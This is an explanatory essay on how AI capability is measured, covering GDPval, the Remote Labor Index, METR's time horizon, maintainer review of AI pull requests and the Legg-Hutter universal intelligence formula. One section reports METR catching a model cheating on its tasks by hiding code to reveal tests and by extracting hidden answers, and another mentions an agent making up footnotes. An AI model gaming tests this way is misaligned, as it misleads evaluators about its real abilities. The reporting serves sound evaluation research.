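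Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index requires more than acceptable work, since the deliverable has to be as good as the freelancer's. However, GDPval's graders don't know which version is human, while the Remote Labor Index's judges use the freelancer's version as the reference and could be harsher on machine work if they expect it to be worse. That bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, because so many of the rejected files were corrupted or incomplete.

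Both benchmarks let the AI submit only once, without asking the client questions or revising after feedback. This probably handicaps the AI more in the Remote Labor Index, where a delivery can contain a dozen parts that all have to be right and consistent with one another. For example, a set of renderings fails if the house changes shape between two of them, even if each picture looks good.

### Twenty steps at 95%

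Suppose that making an animated advert takes twenty steps, from reading the brief to exporting the video, and an AI system gets each step right 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A tester who marked the steps separately would report a 95% success rate, even though nearly two out of three adverts would fail. Small improvements to each step also have a large effect on the whole job. At 99% per step, the chance of a complete advert would rise to 82%.

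Failures often aren't independent. A system that can't use the animation software will fail many steps of an advert that needs it, but easily complete adverts that don't. In the extreme case, all the failures fall on the same 5% of adverts and the other 95% come out perfectly. In the worst case, every advert contains exactly one failure, so none is ever finished even though 95% of steps still succeed.

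A critic that catches and fixes four out of five errors before the next step also raises the effective reliability of each step to 99%, so the chance of finishing is again 82%. This may be why the Center for AI Safety found its critic agent so useful. However, a score from twenty separate tests can be too optimistic because the tester starts each one with clean inputs. In a real project, step twelve starts from whatever the system made in step eleven, which may be good enough to pass but awkward to work with.

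Success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as projects get longer, which suggests that a chain of independent steps is a poor model of it. If every extra hour of work added a few more chances to fail, longer projects would succeed less often. Fable 5's 15.8% probably means that it is fairly reliable at some kinds of project and hopeless at others, rather than that it has about a one-in-six chance at each. GDPval's declining win rates fit the model better, perhaps because its tasks are more alike.

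### Does GDPval predict job automation?

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of job automation. GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts within months of the benchmark's release, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Epoch AI compares benchmark design to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Designers choose clean tasks with a definite end because those are easy to score, but real work is messier.

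Limited economic effects are weak evidence against a capability test because, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. The complaint about easy scoring also doesn't quite apply to GDPval, where graders spend over an hour on each comparison. But GDPval's tasks must make sense to someone who doesn't know the firm, which excludes a lot of what employees do.

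The article's trial of real work is more persuasive. Its author spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI systems to do each of three tasks from his job. Claude Code rebuilt a web page for an economic model, but many of the rebuilt page's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that he would rather have started again. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to Substack and then made up the footnotes.

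This is one person's experience of three tasks, with models that companies have since replaced. He expected quick progress, and gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028. But he did not expect to lose his job, because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do. For example, if Claude wrote better podcast questions, he would spend more of his time on follow-up questions during the recording.

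OpenAI's figures show how high scores can produce small time savings. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks, while GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, making it about 90 times faster. But someone has to check the result, which takes 109 minutes, and then redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 didn't win, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. The total is about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate, and the other figures unchanged, the expert works about 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is too pessimistic in assuming that an expert would redo work that was slightly worse but usable, but it ignores rare disasters, such as a dangerous misdiagnosis.

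Brand and Burnham expect that even if models reach top scores on these benchmarks, people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Most office jobs would change a lot, but they would still exist.

### Which work the benchmarks cover

GDPval's 44 occupations are about 5% of the 831 for which OpenAI calculated total wages, but they account for a much larger share of those wages. Most other tests of AI agents are narrower. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The tasks were concentrated in programming and poorly represented the kinds of work that employ most people and account for most of the economic value.

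When the selection is narrow, a rapid rise in the average score across agent benchmarks could mostly reflect progress in one occupation, even if the individual scores are correct.

A broader sample of occupations can still leave out many kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. However, it included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. The Remote Labor Index covers a far wider range of file types but leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that involves working with other people. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need conversation, confidential data or a firm's own software.

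*JobBench* (2026), another benchmark of professional work, objects that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index choose tasks mainly for their economic value and so tell "a replacement story". But a task's price is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. Models do much better on GDPval, which values its tasks at about $45 an hour, than on the Remote Labor Index, where the average project pays about $22 an hour.

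### Is a satisfied client a human standard?

The Remote Labor Index has some features of an output-based standard. Client acceptance sounds like one, because a client who buys a logo usually cares about the logo and not about who drew it. Judges look only at the finished files, and the AI doesn't have to behave like a freelancer or fill a lasting role. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects when each goes to the cheapest worker, human or machine, who can do it. Like an inflation index, this treats the projects as a basket of goods with a price.

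Even so, the Remote Labor Index is a job-based measure. Its projects exist because people hired freelancers to do them, and the AI has to at least match the freelancer's deliverable. If the freelancer had done a worse job, the AI's score might have been higher.

The judges could drop the human baseline and look only at the brief and the AI's deliverable. Some results would change, since a client might pay $20 for a floor plan slightly worse than a $200 one. The standard would then be independent of how well people do the work, but it would still depend on human taste. The judges would also still be guessing what a client would do, since no client buys the work in the test and the judges spend only about 11 minutes on each project. A real client might discover a fault in the floor plan only once construction starts.

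A tester could judge some projects without the client as well. If a brief specified a shelf bracket that weighs under 200 grams and holds 50 kilograms, the tester could print the AI's design, weigh it and hang a load from it. Anyone could check the result, even if no human engineer had ever designed a bracket that good. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index have no such test, because an advert or a song arrangement succeeds only if people like it.

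## METR's time horizon

Software is easier to check than an advert or a song because a tester can run it and see what happens. METR relied on this when it introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The unit is based on human work, as in a job-based measure, but a computer program does most of the scoring, so nobody has to guess whether a client would be satisfied.

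A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long a person would need to do it. The name leads many people to think the model itself works for two hours. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that this isn't necessarily so, since models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### From stopwatch to curve

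METR's suite had 228 tasks in January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a program to sort things into categories. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

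Next, a model attempts each task six times, and a program marks the attempts. METR plots success against task length and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. So the 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

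On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. The log-odds fall from 1.39 at 27 minutes to 0 at 289 minutes, a span of 3.42 doublings. So β is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, which puts the log-odds at −0.30 and the chance of success at about 43%.

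The curve is shallow. It predicts 71% success on a one-hour task and 22% on one that takes a 40-hour week, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can be expected to fail some much shorter tasks and complete some much longer ones. The same formula would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that extrapolation is too unreliable to take seriously. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

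A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on individual ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model with an eight-hour horizon couldn't necessarily do a programmer's day of work. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows it would often be faster. The tasks are also less messy than most paid work.

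### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025 METR found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth looks faster when measured from a later year. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, it reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 over a year.

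A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of an early GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend since 2023 steeper, shortening the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

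By then the suite had barely enough long tasks to measure the models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, using estimates for the others. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

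METR revised the measure again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also state in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially. But models did much worse on work that required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

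So the exponential trend, which several AGI forecasts extend, is best supported for work that a program can score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in a study of Anthropic that month, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR similarly cautioned that the index behind this estimate measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

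### Three horizons for one model

Automatic marking still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

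METR analysed the same attempts under three rules:

| Attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Are left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Progress at one doubling every 131 days would take about 20 months to cover that gap. Someone could quote 11.3 hours, slightly below the figure for Opus 4.6 four months earlier, to show that AI progress had stalled, or 270 hours to show that it was explosive.

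Counting cheats as successes is the hardest rule to defend. The test is supposed to measure whether the model can produce working software, and a model that steals the answer has only shown that it can get past the marking program, which is a different skill. Counting cheats as failures is more sensible, though it may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. Leaving the attempts out is less neutral than it seems, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

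METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgment is probably right, but METR based very little of it on the time horizon. METR also thinks that the wording of the prompts affects how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed all three numbers.

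### Code that works and code that people accept

A model can also pass the tests without cheating and still produce code that nobody wants. On shared software projects, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main version. The maintainer wants the change to work, but also to be readable, include documentation and tests, and leave everything else intact.

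METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of its attempts, about what would be expected from its one-hour horizon. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged none fit to merge as is. Even the four that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation.

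METR's reviewers were not the maintainers, and 15 is a small sample. METR (2026) fixed both problems in a later study. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software issues, reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The maintainers weren't told which pull requests came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would get 50%.

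Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the code than when the automatic marker did. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

METR also turned these results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5 dropped from 39 minutes to 2 because its code was much less tidy than that of Anthropic's recent models. This gave it the same horizon as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model more than a year older. These estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks, but they suggest that using maintainers instead of tests to judge the code can erase a year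 of apparent progress.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because they had one attempt and no feedback, as in the Remote Labor Index, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults. OpenAI points out that automatic tests from real pull requests can be too strict as well as too generous, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular solution. METR looked for this and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 issues.

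The finding that maintainers' scores are lower than automatic ones is well supported, at least for models up to late 2025. There is also some evidence that maintainers' scores are improving more slowly, but METR calls it weak. They rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automatic scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer significant when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

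### Years of work that a program can check

The gap gets much wider when models can check their own work. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, looked at very large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An example is writing a replacement for an existing program, since you can run both and compare the results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that by March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such jobs, about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be six 40-hour weeks.

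This works because the model can write a set of tests, run its program, fix whatever fails, and repeat until its budget runs out. A bad decision does little harm if a test catches it the next day. Easy checking also helps in training, because developers can automatically reward a model for every success.

METR's tasks give a model only part of this advantage. A program marks the result, but the model often can't see the tests, so it has to judge whether it has finished. Redwood Research thinks the jump from METR's tasks to ones the model can check itself is much larger than the jump between tasks that are hard for anyone to check and tasks a developer can mark automatically.

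The 20-fold figure is one author's informed guess. It rests partly on his attempts to have AI build two pieces of software that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance from him, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the programs had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. On a piece of AI research, where good ideas mattered more, the models made only about a week's progress. He finds that models have poor "taste", meaning the ability to make sensible choices when the answer isn't obvious, and that it is improving much more slowly than their other abilities.

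Work inside AI companies is a useful comparison because it includes far more of what a programmer is employed to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

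A logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October crosses 50% at a little over two hours, even though the best models' horizons had been too long for METR's suite to measure since May. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

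The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening every month, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Redwood Research had estimated the gap between METR's suite and work at AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and didn't think it was growing quickly. They may disagree partly because they use different success rates. OpenAI's agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so the 50% horizon can rise a lot while the 80% horizon barely moves.

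AI will therefore look much more capable to someone who measures only what a program can check than to an employer, and it will probably seem to be improving faster. The evidence for the difference in capability is strong. The difference in speed depends on how reliable the employer needs the work to be, and an employer who can't easily check the results will usually want a success rate much higher than 50%.

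### What is an hour to a machine?

The time a task takes people is a sensible measure of how hard it is for them, because they tend to find long tasks harder than short ones. Different things are hard for machines. The restaurant's porters take 15 hours to wash 3,000 plates, but it would be absurd to say the dishwashing machine has a 15-hour horizon. METR rules out such cases by requiring that a task not split easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which every fix reveals a new fault.

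Even with that rule, an hour of human work doesn't represent a constant amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

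Nguyen and Fithian still found human time to be a good guide to difficulty overall, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. But a straight line on the chart doesn't prove that models are becoming more capable at a steady rate, because equal distances along it can represent different increases in difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection to every measure of AI capability. Claiming that progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and he argues that no such scale exists.

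The conversion from hours to difficulty also changes with the type of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If so, a model might complete a day's programming and still fail at two minutes of clicking through an unfamiliar website, and no single number of hours would describe how capable it was. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, doesn't use human hours. That lets it combine very different tests, but a ten-point rise on the index doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work.

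## Mental faculties and universal intelligence

Two well-known definitions of general intelligence avoid the problem of converting hours into difficulty because neither mentions work. One scores a machine on the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. The other is a formula that adds up a machine's success in every environment a computer could simulate. The formula doesn't refer to people, so it is the most likely candidate for a measure of generality that is independent of human beings.

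### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, who calls the economic definition a retreat, is a co-author.

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave those three out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors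 and limbs. They group the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
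| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name somebody you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

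GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Developers work around this gap by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once, such as all the code in a project, so that its working memory substitutes for long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Similarly, a kitchen porter who forgot every shift overnight could still wash plates, but somebody would have to show them round the kitchen before each shift.

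Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two scores in August 2026, though companies had released much stronger models. In 2025 the team considered a score of 100% unlikely within a year. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, they thought only long-term memory storage needed a research breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering could close the other gaps. One of them, Adam Khoja, gave even odds that some model would reach 95% by the end of 2028.

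### What the total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. For example, storing and retrieving memories are one ability in the list of 16, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had merged the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. If they had dropped mathematics and counted memory storage twice, it would have scored 47%.

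However, no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. Weights can change a ranking only when each system is better than the other at something.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to add the ten scores together, even though they compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. In a total, strength in mathematics makes up for a lack of memory. Multiplying the scores would fit the comparison better, and both models would then get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

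"A Definition of AGI" describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It tests what well-educated individuals can often do, not the combined skills of the whole workforce, which no single person could match. A score of 100% still requires mastery of everything in the tests, so a graduate who has forgotten calculus would fall short. The paper doesn't claim that the score predicts automation, and it uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The distinction matters because GPT-5 scored 57% on these tests but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

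### Do human tests work on machines?

A short test can tell you a lot about a person because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. That pattern might not hold for a machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagined a set of separate programs for continuing number sequences, matching shapes and solving analogies. Together, the programs might get a respectable IQ score and still be nearly useless at anything else.

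There is some evidence that human tests can give misleading results for machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that language models ranked differently on human psychometric tests than by their behaviour on similar tasks, and that for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This means a test's good record with people isn't enough to establish that it works on machines. Sexism and racism are attitudes rather than abilities, though, so the result doesn't show that a mathematics test fails on machines. Aguilera Briones makes the same point about the Cattell-Horn-Carroll tests needing more than a good record with people, and adds that the definition leaves it unclear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

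Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the risk by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can write new questions for a task or reword the old ones, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. But two testers can then give the same model different scores.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, takes the same approach with ten "cognitive faculties", including perception, reasoning and memory. The essay *Humanitas ex machina* objects that creativity isn't among the ten, and notes that Burnell and colleagues admit they aren't sure where to put it. It also argues that a comparison with people can mislead even when it is accurate. An AI accountant that is 80% as good as a human one and 99% cheaper might be well worth having, depending on what it lacks. A client could put up with an accountant that is tactless about overspending,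 but not with one that makes up income.

The essay argues more broadly that every kind of intelligence looks uneven when measured by another kind's abilities. AI models look uneven to us, just as we would to a dog, which can smell far more than we can. A measure that wasn't based on any particular species' abilities would avoid this problem.

### A formula without people

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to a fly, a dog or a chatbot as well as to a person. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence and found a common idea in them, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

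Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set.

An environment is everything the agent interacts with. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Guessing one head is best if the coins are fair. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change strategy.

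V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. They also require that a computer could simulate the environment, including any element of chance. That still leaves infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity. Legg and Hutter note that nobody has found a physical process that a computer couldn't in principle simulate, so the real world may well be one of these environments.

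K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will produce them.

The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Some weighting like this is necessary, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. This one also rewards agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but we consider 10 the intelligent answer.

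The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. It scores below a basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain processes information from our particular senses, so they thought we might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

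Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by testing it on a large sample of environments. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a similar test from sequence puzzles, using a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The test gives "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) a complexity of 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) a complexity of 12. People have taken it, with plausible results.

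Legg and Hutter use the example of randomness to defend having a definition of intelligence that nobody can fully test. A random sequence has no patterns. Statisticians can check for only some of the possible patterns, but it would be a mistake to redefine "random" as "passes our current tests", since somebody could then design a patterned sequence that passes them all.

### Two agents, two environments

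The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of "reference machine", the computer that runs the programs. An example with two environments shows how much this can matter.

| | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | K on one machine | K on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Environment 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 | 3 |

On the first machine, environment 1 has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and environment 2 has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119, and B's is 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094, so A is more intelligent. On the second machine the weights swap, and B scores higher, at 0.141 to A's 0.053, though neither agent has changed.

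A scores 0.4 higher in environment 1 and 0.8 lower in environment 2, so A ranks higher overall only if environment 1 has more than twice the weight of environment 2. This requires environment 1's program to be more than one bit shorter. The ranking can therefore depend on a difference of a couple of bits in program length, which is determined by the design of a hypothetical computer.

The choice of machine can greatly affect the weights, because a small change in K can be a huge change in weight. The standard defence is that the choice can't matter very much, since any universal computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so K can't change by more than the translator's length. But a translator of just 100 bits would allow a weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion.

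Legg and Hutter call their measure objective, but they accept that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest using only very simple machines, and expect that the choice of machine would then make little difference for highly intelligent agents. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report that both men helped write, says the choice may still matter in practice.

They are probably right about agents that do well almost everywhere. If A had matched B in environment 2, no reference machine could have put B ahead, just as no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5. Such a ranking is objective in a strong sense, because it doesn't depend on what the designer thinks is important. But it is possible only when one system is at least as good as the other at everything. AI models from rival companies usually have different strengths, so somebody has to choose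 weights to rank them.

Even with a fixed machine, the weights can rank agents oddly. Suppose agent C earns 0.01 more than agent D in a single 10-bit environment, while D earns the full reward in a million 40-bit environments where C earns nothing. C's advantage adds 0.01/2^10, or about 0.00001, to its score. D's adds 1,000,000/2^40, about a tenth as much, so the formula ranks C as more intelligent. Real agents are unlikely to be so lopsided, since one that can handle complicated environments can usually handle simple ones. But chess takes far more than 40 bits to describe, and building a factory takes far more than chess, so success at most things people want done would barely affect the score.

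The formula is therefore objective in two of the three senses described earlier, because it does not depend on human roles or human ability levels. It is less objective in the third sense, because nobody can check an agent's exact score.

### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Leaving people out of the definition is more attractive if human intelligence isn't general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that it isn't. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as seeing and walking, which feel easy to us but are hard for computers, while chess is hard for us but easy for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but programs that aren't particularly difficult to write play far better than he does. Goldfeder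 and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that we think we are general because we can't see our own blind spots.

The Carlsen example is better evidence about the level of human ability than about its breadth. It shows that people are far from the best possible chess players. But people can learn both chess and driving, though our ancestors' survival never depended on either, while a chess program can't learn to drive. That seems to count in favour of human generality.

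Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also object that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

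That is true of every possible learner. There are about a million combinations of 20 yes-or-no inputs, so the number of different rules that give a yes or no answer to every combination has more than 300,000 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so knowing half of a rule's answers would not help a learner predict the other half. If failing at nearly all of them makes people specialised, then no learner could be general. The word "general" is more useful if it refers to problems that have some structure to find.

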